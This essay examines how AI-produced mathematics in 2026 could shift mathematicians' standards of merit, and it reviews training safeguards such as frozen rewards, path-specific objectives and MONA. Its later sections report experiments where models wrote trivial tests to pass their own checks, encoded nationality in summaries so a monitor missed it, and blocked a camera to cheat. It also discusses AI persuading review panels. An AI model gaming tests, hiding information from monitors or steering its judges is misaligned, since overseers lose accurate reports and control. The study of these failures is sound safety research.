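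A checker can't determine how much a proof matters. In March, Terence Tao explained that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected link between two areas. Alpöge's proof may contain either, but Williams reports that it is still too long and too rough for anyone to tell. Mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If that proof is correct too, the credit they give each proof will show how much they value qualities other than correctness.

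Leech and colleagues had to judge the significance of the October results within days. They drew on mathematicians' remarks and on a list of 500 open problems that AI systems had chosen as the most important in mathematics. The release appeared to solve 90 of them. One paper proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues pointed to a follow-up paper, and to four other papers in the same release that cite the proof, as signs that it would lead to further work.

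These are small examples of two ways AI could influence a standard: AI systems rate the importance of AI work, and one AI paper makes another look fruitful. The examples probably misled nobody, because number theorists had their own reasons to care about the theorem. Readers could be misled more easily about an obscure result whose importance rested mainly on an AI's list and on other AI papers.

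### Mathematicians' demands and the companies' replies

The first organised response, the Leiden Declaration (2026), came before most of these results. A working group of 16 people, most of them mathematicians, published it on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed. The group wants to preserve values that include shared standards of "depth, difficulty, and significance". It warns that research questions may be prioritised for their "amenability to automated mathematics" rather than for what experts judge to be their deeper significance. It also thinks universities and funders may begin to reward the use of AI, and work on problems that suit it, for their own sake.

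The warning is a forecast, and the declaration presents no measurements to support it. The October release suggests how it could come true. The model solved about 9 per cent of the problems it tried, and these were presumably better suited to a machine than the rest. If mathematicians spend the next few years extending those solutions, the field will drift towards what AI does well. But they might just as easily turn to the problems it didn't solve, where there is more left for them to do.

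In September, more than twenty winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a second declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the declaration's central complaint that companies harm mathematics when they solve its problems as a benchmark.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, based at the Institute for Advanced Study, made more specific demands. After OpenAI announced that it had many results but gave no details, the group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies. It published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* on 29 September 2026. Two of its recommendations bear directly on standards. The group wants companies to explain how they chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty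 their models failed to solve. It also wants the work of understanding the results to remain "organic and community led", with existing non-profit bodies deciding which efforts to fund.

OpenAI consulted the group and followed part of this advice a week later. It published figures on how many problems the model had attempted, along with summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. It also announced that it would fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI. It said it would keep testing unreleased models on mathematics, which the group had asked companies to stop doing.

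A later programme comes closer to the group's recommendation on money. According to *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the Simons Foundation will distribute 15 million dollars through a programme it set up with OpenAI and Anthropic. The money will pay for workshops, checking AI results and developing norms. One critic objected that most of it will help the companies process their own output. Even with a neutral foundation in charge, money that goes mainly to people who study AI results could increase those people's influence, as the drug companies' grants did for some heart researchers.

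### New measures of merit

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a former research mathematician, offers an explanation of why AI has upset the old system of rewards. He argues that mathematicians create value mainly through new concepts but have given the best jobs to whoever proved the hardest theorems. This worked because people could rarely prove a hard theorem without inventing a concept. Bessis himself made his reputation by solving a classical conjecture, but he thinks his better work was a definition that made the solution possible. If an AI can prove a hard theorem without supplying a useful concept, proving the theorem is no longer good evidence of one.

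On this account, a hard theorem, like polished prose, is no longer a reliable sign of understanding. A hiring committee that always wanted deep understanding, and used theorems to judge it, now needs another way to judge it, though its standard may not have changed.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" based on who proved what first, and to value understanding, judgement, vision and communication. Committees would rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring, because papers alone no longer show what their authors can do. Passing off a borrowed proof is much harder in an oral examination than in a paper. But oral examinations also favour confident speakers and people the committee already knows, so they could bring back the reliance on reputation that anonymous review of papers is meant to reduce.

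Amit Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, thinks the change can't wait for agreement. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026), he reports that monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv have almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected fields. As long as the rewards go to whoever is first, a mathematician does best by using AI to solve as many problems as possible and spending little time on the writing. Once some do this, the others have to follow or lose out. Harlev asks hiring committees to state in this year's job advertisements which activities they value, and leaves that choice to each committee. That would preserve some of the variety that Tao considers healthy, since one committee's mistake would not affect the whole field.

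Other proposals go further. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) calls on departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and to give papers written without it more weight in promotion. It also suggests letting anyone who demonstrates an author's understanding of a work claim co-ownership of it, even after publication. The second idea is easier to apply, because a journal can test what someone understands but can't see whether they used AI.

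Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would subtract from a paper's merit everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would remain for choosing the problem, making the decisive observation, creating concepts and organising a theory. An example with invented marks shows how this could change a ranking:

| | Concepts | Proof | Old total | Total without the proof |
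|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Paper B | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

Mathematicians ranked paper A above paper B until AI could produce both proofs, and now they rank paper B higher. Neither paper has changed, and nobody has come to admire the AI's style. An AI can therefore change what a community rewards just by making previously rewarded work easy to produce.

Whether this counts as influence over the standard depends on why mathematicians valued hard proofs. We can imagine telling a panel from a community that never had the AI that a machine could write both proofs in an afternoon. If the panel had valued hard proofs only as evidence of skill, it would now prefer paper B too, and the standard has not changed. If it had valued them for their own sake, it would still prefer paper A, and the AI has changed the standard.

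Vincent Runge, a mathematician at Université Paris-Saclay, imagines a change in the opposite direction. In *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026), he describes a future in which papers exist mainly to help people understand mathematics and a machine measures the field's progress. This would give an AI control over part of an open criterion, because measuring progress involves judging which results matter.

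### Public good or human practice

András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, thinks much of this debate confuses mathematicians' interests with the purpose of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that the purpose is to advance public knowledge. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who turn down a cure that AI could find in weeks because they value the slow process of experiment. Mathematicians who want to keep AI away from certain problems face a similar choice. If the problems don't matter to the public, it is hard to say why the public should pay anyone to study them. If they do matter, the public loses something when solutions are delayed, and those who want a delay should explain what the public gains from it.

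In *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), Tarik Aougab of Haverford College considers the view that mathematics flourishes as long as someone or something generates truths, and rejects it because mathematics is by definition a human practice. This fits MacIntyre's account, but a definition can't settle the disagreement with Juhász, who could accept Aougab's definition and still want the machine's theorems.

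Timothy Gowers gives a better reason to worry in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, where he explains why he didn't sign the declaration. He supposes that AI will one day solve most problems, that checkers will confirm the solutions and that language models will explain them well. Mathematicians would lose the pleasure of the struggle, but he doubts that a tiny group's enjoyment is reason enough to resist. He fears that people would then stop spending years becoming experts. He compares the outcome to a pandemic that kills every mathematician but leaves the libraries intact, after which reviving the tradition would take decades.

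To prevent this, Gowers would give most of the credit for an AI's solution to the person who digests and explains it, and much less to the person who typed the prompt. He admits that AI may soon explain mathematics better than people do. If AI wrote a different textbook for each reader, mathematicians would have little in common to discuss. A language model could restore a shared culture by teaching many people the same things, but it would then be choosing what they learn. Gowers notes that a system capable of such social engineering would raise safety issues of its own.

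Juhász and Gowers disagree less than they first appear to, since both want people to keep the ability to understand and explore mathematics. Juhász points out that a readable AI proof gives people new techniques to study. The Riemann proof doesn't yet do this, though 凤凰网 reports that mathematicians at Waterloo and elsewhere have begun to write a readable guide to it. They still disagree about what happens if few people study these techniques. Theorems about fluids or tumours would still be true and could still be useful, but without a community of experts, only AI systems would be left to judge how deep a theorem is.

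### The next generation of judges

The early-career mathematicians who stay in the field will referee the papers and write the textbooks of the 2030s. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three researchers at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions and collected almost all the answers before the October release. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports the main figures. About 70 per cent said their chance of continuing in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and 9 per cent said it had risen. About 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research, and 76 per cent expected a permanent post to be harder to get.

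The survey began in one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. They also answered during an alarming few months, and many who expected to leave may stay. But even a loss much smaller than 70 per cent would noticeably reduce the number of future experts.

The answers also complicate the plan to reward explanation. According to 凤凰网, respondents' most common reasons for choosing mathematics were to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, with solving problems third. This seems to favour a standard based on understanding, yet more than half would leave if research consisted only of digesting AI proofs. One of them compared an AI proof to a sound bridge between two peaks: you can walk across it, but if you have never touched the rock in the valley, you won't know why the bridge has to be there. For these mathematicians, understanding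 comes from doing the work, so a standard that rewards them for explaining someone else's proof may offer too little of what drew them to the field.

### Towards AI's strengths or away from them

The written proposals mostly shift credit away from what AI does best. Moritz Kaßmann, a German mathematician quoted by 凤凰网, says that until the end of August the central question in appointments was still who had proved a theorem first. He now wants exposition, community-building and new directions to count for more. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist who welcomes AI and is founding a journal for AI-assisted mathematics, expects the taste to recognise good questions to become the ability hardest for machines to replace. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) predicts that work machines do easily will eventually lose its value, at least with hiring committees.

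Juhász is suspicious of the timing. He observes that most mathematicians used to prize problem-solving and regard theory-building as a means to it, and that the view that problem-solving is instead a means to theory-building began to circulate once AI had become better than they were at solving problems.

One criterion, rigour, is shifting towards formal proof, which AI makes easier. Few mathematicians used to write formal proofs, because it took so long. AGMAI now asks companies to formalise their results as far as possible, and the Leiden Declaration encourages ordinary authors to do so where feasible. Gowers thinks rigorous proof will matter even more in an age of AI, and he recently had an AI system formalise a complicated paper without needing to know any Lean. The change suits the companies, but mathematicians already cared about rigour and are asking for more of it now that it takes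 less work.

Mathematicians are writing the new criteria themselves, but AI companies influence the conditions under which they do so. For example, OpenAI employees chose which 4,000 problems to try and when to publish. The working group behind the Leiden Declaration complains that mathematicians have a recognised voice in public policy but no comparable voice in corporate decisions like these.

It is too early to know which criteria hiring committees will apply. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) argues that departments will hire people who add to human understanding and communicate it well, and notes that the next few hiring seasons will test this, since anyone will be able to see who got the jobs. A department could say it values understanding but keep counting papers, in which case AI would help those who publish most.

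### Applying the four tests

The four tests for telling reform from capture give different results for the proposed move towards understanding and the possible drift towards questions that suit machines.

Earlier judges would have disagreed about the value of exposition. Bessis quotes G. H. Hardy, who considered it work for second-rate minds, and William Thurston, who wrote that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding" and not theorems by themselves. But they would have recognised each other's reasons, and almost none would have accepted that a question deserves attention because a machine can answer it.

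Every mathematician working today has been exposed to AI, so the best substitute for an unexposed mathematician's view is a statement made before AI could do research. Thurston made his remark about two years before he died in 2012, long before anyone had to defend a job against a language model. His remark is good evidence that a mathematician can arrive at the new standard without AI, though he admitted that he could speak freely because he no longer feared how others would judge him.

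A department can rewrite its job advertisement every year, so new hiring criteria are easy to reverse, but a generation of experts who had left would be much harder to replace. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* makes a related argument that mathematicians who prefer to work without AI should be protected, because nobody can be sure the field won't need them.

The answer to who benefits is the most awkward one, because people already established in a practice can bend its standards to their own strengths, just as a newcomer can. A drift towards machine-friendly questions would favour the AI companies, while the move towards understanding favours human mathematicians, particularly established ones. Some respondents to the survey described "proof digestion" as a comfortable idea for professors with secure jobs, and doubted that anyone would fund young people to do it.

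Future events could show whether that is happening. Suppose AI systems come to write the clearest expositions and invent the most useful definitions. Mathematicians who value understanding for its own sake would have reason to praise that work as they would a colleague's. If they instead concluded that exposition and definitions had never mattered much either, that would suggest their real criterion was whatever people could still do better than machines.

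### Whether any AI is aiming at the standard

The pressure on mathematics in 2026 comes from the amount and quality of AI output and from decisions made by people at a few companies. There seems to be no evidence that an AI system has tried to change what mathematicians value.

The nearest relevant observation concerns correctness. Some people feared that an AI told to prove something in Lean might look for a bug to exploit in the checker, since that would be easier than finding a proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) having seen no AI agent try this unless someone had asked it to. This is one expert's experience, and cheating a checker would not change mathematicians' taste.

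OpenAI's method in October also gave its model little opportunity to plan a change in taste, since most of the results came from one prompt and a few hours of work. Outsiders have a harder time ruling out learned influence, which needs no plan, because OpenAI released the prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results.

Gowers doubts that companies could use their money to persuade mathematicians to admire work they find dull. In his experience, mathematicians respond to a result by saying that it does X but not Y, and the companies then feel challenged to do Y. As long as mathematicians choose Y for their own reasons, AI development follows their standard. Under a rule like Guo's, they would instead choose Y by checking what AI can't yet do, and each new model would change the standard again.

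## Ways to keep standards out of the producer's reach

No AI seems to be trying to change mathematicians' standards yet, but developers could give one a reason to by rewarding it in the wrong way. They can remove that reason in training. Mathematicians would still have to protect their own judgement, because an AI can change a standard just by writing a great deal, even if it has nothing to gain from the change.

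### Scoring by the earlier standard

The simplest remedy is to keep scoring the AI's work by the standard that judges held before they read it. In the illustration with five papers, keeping w, the weight on power, at its original 0.3 makes the AI switch from the powerful but shallower type 2 works to type 1, and it gains nothing by changing the judges' standard.

Developers could keep standards out of an AI's reach by training a reward model on verdicts that referees gave before AI papers became common. The AI then couldn't increase its reward by changing the judges, whether through flattery, teaching or any other means, because their later opinions wouldn't count. This method wouldn't correct mistakes in the original verdicts.

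The drawback is that the AI stops learning from people. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, likes while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They warn that retraining the chatbot from time to time may not help, because Charlie may by then ask for more of the same.

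Retraining can also bring back the incentive. Suppose developers update w after every five works, and the AI plans ten works ahead. If it starts with five type 2 works, it earns 26.0 points, 3.0 fewer than it could have earned. By then the judges' weight on power has risen to 0.8, and once the developers adopt that weight, five more type 2 works earn 36.0. The total is 62.0, compared with 58.0 for ten type 1 works.

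### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more flexible method. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. Their main example is users' preferences, and a community's idea of depth would also fit. An agent has an incentive to control something delicate if its actions affect that thing and that thing affects its reward. The method removes this path from the agent's training in three steps:

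1. Developers choose a default behaviour for the AI, such as following a policy they already trust.
2. They estimate how the judges' standard would develop under that default.
3. They score the AI's actions as if the standard would follow that course whatever the AI did.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay put, so it goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, though, it takes the short way.

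An AI mathematician with this objective could therefore keep up with changes that people made to the standard. If human authors raised w to 0.4, it would start to write type 2 works, which a permanently frozen score would discourage. But it would also use changes it had caused by accident, as the agent in the example does when its own random move knocks the person into the river. This matters if developers use the simplest version of the method, which treats the present standard as fixed at each decision. Once w passes 0.375, the AI prefers type 2 works, and each one raises w further, so it would push the judges all the way to w = 1 even though it has no incentive to move them.

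Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built. It slowed the drift in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even a program that chose articles at random caused some, because the simulated readers always became more interested in whatever they saw. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate thing is also stable, meaning that it is unlikely to get worse when nobody is trying to change it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that people's political views may be fairly stable because influences reach them from many directions. A field loses that protection when it gets most of its reading from one AI.

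The method also requires developers to have a way to observe the judges' standard and a model of how it would have changed without the AI. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't show how it would have changed, so developers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions. They then have to decide which changes in people are off limits, which Farquhar and colleagues recognise as a complicated ethical decision.

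### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the rewards it leads to later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

value of an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

In myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), the overseer approves an action based on how useful it looks for the future, without waiting to see what happens. The AI can still carry out long plans, but training teaches it only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

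One experiment with MONA comes close to showing an AI changing a standard, because the AI writes the tests that later judge its own work. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. It earned points for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they were thorough. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, its test used an already sorted list, so a program that returned the list unchanged would pass. When trained with MONA and the same rewards, the model wrote a program that sorted the list. The model trained the ordinary way scored higher in training but did worse on hidden tests.

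In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided each case from its own summary. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor didn't notice. With MONA, it scored about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.

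The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole but could cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original project's data that an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5 per cent of the time, and one trained with MONA never did. The MONA agent, whose approval came from an ideal overseer, did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. When Heath instead used approval from a program that had learned from examples, the best run showed no cheating but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have avoided cheating because it had learned to do very little.

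An approver would rate the likely value of each paper by an AI mathematician before other mathematicians had read it. The AI would get no credit for changing referees' tastes unless the approver foresaw the change and welcomed it. At w = 0.3, the AI would write type 1 works unless the approver favoured type 2 by more than 0.6 points.

The AI would still have a reason to win over the approver. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to control later rewards but not the incentive to control the present approval. They also found that cheating returned when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan experiment, they based approval on the decisions that an unchanging copy of the model made from the AI's summaries, and the AI again learned to hide nationality in the summaries. An approver who waited to see a paper's citations or prizes would make the same mistake of basing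 approval on outcomes, which would be tempting because a paper's value is much easier to judge ten years later.

MONA's main drawback is that it limits originality. Farquhar and colleagues think an AI trained this way would find it difficult or impossible to learn something like AlphaGo's move 37, because human experts couldn't foresee its value. In mathematics, the method might rule out the strange ideas that people would most want from an AI. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still mostly detect and correct cheating by those systems.

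### Drift without an incentive

None of these methods stops drift caused by the volume of the AI's work. They change what the AI gains, but in the model of a moving canon, an AI with a given style and share of new work moves the canon at the same speed regardless of what its developers reward.

Freezing the standard used to score an AI can even make it harder for a field to change its own standards, if the AI produces much of the field's work. Suppose human mathematicians find good reasons to change their standard in 2030, but an AI that writes most of the papers still works to the standard of 2026. Students will mostly read papers in the older style, and the AI will pull the field back to a standard that the field's best judges have abandoned.

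*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a method that targets a recommender's effect on users' preferences instead of its incentive to change them. Before releasing the system, developers estimate how it would shift those preferences, compare the result with shifts they consider safe, and penalise the system for going beyond them. In simulations, penalised systems caused shifts significantly closer to the safe ones.

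Penalizing an AI for any shift it causes in a field's standards could limit unintended shifts as well as deliberate ones. But a very productive AI could avoid shifting the field's taste only by writing less or by writing like everyone else. The penalty might also give it a reason to keep judges from changing their standards when they had good grounds to do so.

### Unexposed panels and old papers

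A community needs a stable point of comparison to notice that its standards have drifted. It could set up a panel of judges who avoid the AI's work, then compare the panel's rankings with those of ordinary referees. A growing difference would be a warning, whether or not anyone had intended the change.

Twitter once kept a comparison group of this kind. When it began personalising users' main feeds by algorithm in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of users with posts in chronological order, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021). These users still saw posts that people with personalised feeds had shared, so Huszár and colleagues think their comparison probably understates the effects of personalisation.

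Mathematicians on a panel would have the same problem. They would hear about the AI's theorems from colleagues and students, and since everyone in the field has already met AI work, members of a panel formed now would at best be less exposed than their peers. They would also miss important results. A mathematician who had started avoiding AI work in early 2026 would have missed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. And judging the AI's papers would itself expose the panel to them, so the community would need a steady supply of new members who were expert but had read little recent work.

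Old papers are easier to protect. A journal could keep a set of them and ask its current referees to judge them again every few years, as the Duke study did with its repeated idea over about three weeks. This would detect changes in both who judges and individual referees' taste. Some changes would be harder to measure, since Zhang and colleagues found that researchers' ratings of the same idea were much less consistent for clarity (0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement) than for originality (0.60).

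*Fifty years of A-level mathematics*, by Jones, Wheadon and colleagues, is a model for such a test, although it did the reverse and had one group of judges compare work from different years. The study used 66 scripts from the 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012 A-levels, exams that British students take before university. Twenty doctoral students made 5,000 comparisons between answers, each time choosing the better mathematician. A researcher had retyped the questions and copied out the answers so that their appearance didn't reveal their age, and no judge guessed the study's purpose. The judges' choices suggested that standards had fallen since the 1960s, but gave no evidence of a fall since the 1990s.

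Research papers would be harder to disguise. A referee may recognise an old paper or know what became of its main result, so a journal would have to choose obscure papers and tell every referee the same facts about their later uses. The journal would also need a large set of papers. Suppose referees prefer the shorter of two proofs in 60 of 100 pairs in 2026 and in 45 of 100 in 2031. If the verdicts are independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 30.

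Jones and colleagues mention an objection to comparing standards over time: what experts value also changes. A test for drift is meant to measure that change. But it wouldn't show whether AI had caused the change or whether the change was for the worse. It also wouldn't stop the drift, so teachers and editors would have to act on the results.

### Labels, limits and rival suppliers

A label could record which AI helped with a paper and what it did. Mathematicians could then count the AI's citations of its own work separately, which would make it harder for AI papers to inflate one another's apparent importance. Developers could also use the labels to filter training data. But people can grow used to a style even when they know where it comes from, and some may mark down good work because of its label. A label that mentions only "AI assistance" will soon give readers little information, since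 most biomedical papers already show signs of it. A useful label would have to show whether the AI chose the problem, found the proof or only edited the prose, and journals would struggle to check this.

A journal could also limit the share of its papers that come from one AI. The model of a moving canon gives a rough idea of the effect, if the field replaces a tenth of its canon each period:

| AI's share of new work | Periods to halve the gap if people only copy the canon | How far the canon moves towards the AI's style if people keep some independent taste |
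|---|---|---|
| 5% | 138 | 21% |
| 10% | 69 | 36% |
| 25% | 27 | 63% |
| 50% | 13.5 | 83% |

The last column uses the earlier assumption that each human work lies a fifth of the way from the canon to an independent style. If people had no independent taste, a limit would only delay the canon's shift. Even under this assumption, a limit of 10 per cent lets the AI move the canon more than a third of the way.

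Another drawback of limits is that they exclude correct and useful theorems. Juhász would ask what the public gains from that. A community could reduce this loss by letting AI systems post as many results as they like in an open archive and limiting only their share of prizes, commissioned surveys and course reading, which influence what newcomers admire more than the archive does. People could still evade the limit by submitting AI work under their own names.

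With several suppliers, mathematicians who dislike a new version of one system can switch to another. But having several suppliers protects taste only if their systems have different tastes, and the evidence on AI judges gives some reason to doubt that they do. In the model, three AIs with the same style move the canon just as one would, while the effects of AIs with different styles partly cancel out. Before relying on several suppliers, a community should check whether their systems rank the same papers differently. A limit on a producer's share should also count systems with the same taste as one producer.

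Moving AI systems from journal to journal may not protect standards, even though no system would stay long enough to benefit from the tastes it had changed. Krueger and colleagues proposed a similar rotation for recommenders. In their tests of path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues found that this rotation slowed drift at first but led to more drift in the end, because it also made the programs more accurate.

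### Teaching people to judge

All of the community's safeguards need people who can judge without AI. Teachers could have students rank papers and defend their rankings before seeing an AI's verdict, and could assign work from before AI systems wrote mathematics. This would help prevent capture through lost skill, but it takes a lot of teachers' time and works only if enough young people stay in the field.

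Journals could also test their referees. Jones and colleagues accepted only judges who scored more than 70 per cent on a two-hour exam of questions like those they would be judging, and everyone passed. But an exam tests competence rather than taste. Teachers who have come to admire the AI's style will pass that taste on to their students, even if they also train them carefully to find errors.

### Frozen and free standards

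Behind the practical problems is a dilemma:

1. A community either fixes its open standards at some date or lets them change in response to new work.
2. If it fixes them, its members can't learn from new work to value something new.
3. That kind of learning is much of what makes a practice worth joining.
4. If it lets them change, whoever produces most of the new work can move them.
5. A very productive AI will produce most of the new work.
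6. So the community must either give up much of what makes the practice worth joining or let the AI move its standards.

The third premise is hard to deny. If a school of painting had fixed its standard before Rembrandt, it could have praised his technique but not learned from him what a portrait might be. The fourth is too strong if judges respond to reasons and not just to what they see most often, though familiarity clearly influences them. A community has some control over whether the fifth holds, because it can limit an AI's share of what newcomers read.

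The first premise treats the community's standard and the AI's score as the same thing, but developers can freeze the score and leave mathematicians free to change their minds. The developers would have to update the score occasionally so that the AI didn't hold the field back, and an AI that planned ahead could exploit the updates. Combining a frozen score with MONA would help. An AI that doesn't plan beyond its current paper has no reason to prepare the judges for the next update, so in the ten-work example it would write type 1 works throughout, as long as its approver didn't favour type 2. This combination is probably the best option in training, but the judges' standard could still drift between updates because of the volume of the AI's work.

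A community could also refuse to score the AI by a new standard until judges who had not been exposed to the new work accepted the reasons for the standard. The judges would study the work and the arguments for it, then vote. They would need to see the work itself, because a written argument may not be able to replace it, just as none could have replaced Rembrandt's pictures. This would expose the judges to the work, but slowly and alongside the arguments against it.

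If the panel had to vote unanimously, a single member could block any change. This rule would be similar in spirit to ParetoUD, the cautious objective from Carroll and colleagues. A two-thirds majority would let more changes through but would override people with reasonable objections. The panel would also have to reconsider changes it had rejected. Mathematicians took decades to accept Cantor's infinite sets, and a panel in 1880 might well have voted against them.

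### A producer that argues well

If the AI is far more capable than the panel, it might win every vote. That is dangerous if it could have convinced the same people of the opposite, but not if it wins because it is right.

Suppose half of all proposed changes are good. If the panel accepts 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones, an accepted change has an 80 per cent chance of being good. Now suppose the AI argues so well that the panel accepts 95 per cent of the good ones and 90 per cent of the bad ones. The chance that an accepted change is good falls to about 51 per cent, so the community learns almost nothing about a change's quality from the panel's approval.

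A community could test an AI's influence over votes on standards by having it argue for opposite changes before two similar panels. If it convinced both, the votes would reflect its skill and not the merits of either change. The community could also bring in a rival AI to argue the other side, which would help if the rival was equally capable and had different tastes.

A stricter rule would require human mathematicians to restate the AI's case in their own words and defend it without the AI's help. This would exclude arguments that nobody understands, some of which might be good. MONA sacrifices originality in a similar way. Planting arguments for false theorems could test how easily the panel is fooled about proofs, but a panel that does well on this test might still be easy to mislead about mathematical depth.

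None of these checks would reliably stop a far more capable AI that was determined to establish a particular standard. It could find arguments that people could restate, and a rival with similar tastes might not oppose it. The panel is much safer if the AI has no stake in the result, so the community's safeguards depend partly on the developers' safeguards. MONA leaves the AI with a reason to persuade whoever approves its papers. Those people should not also vote on the standard, because training would then reward the AI for learning to persuade the voters.
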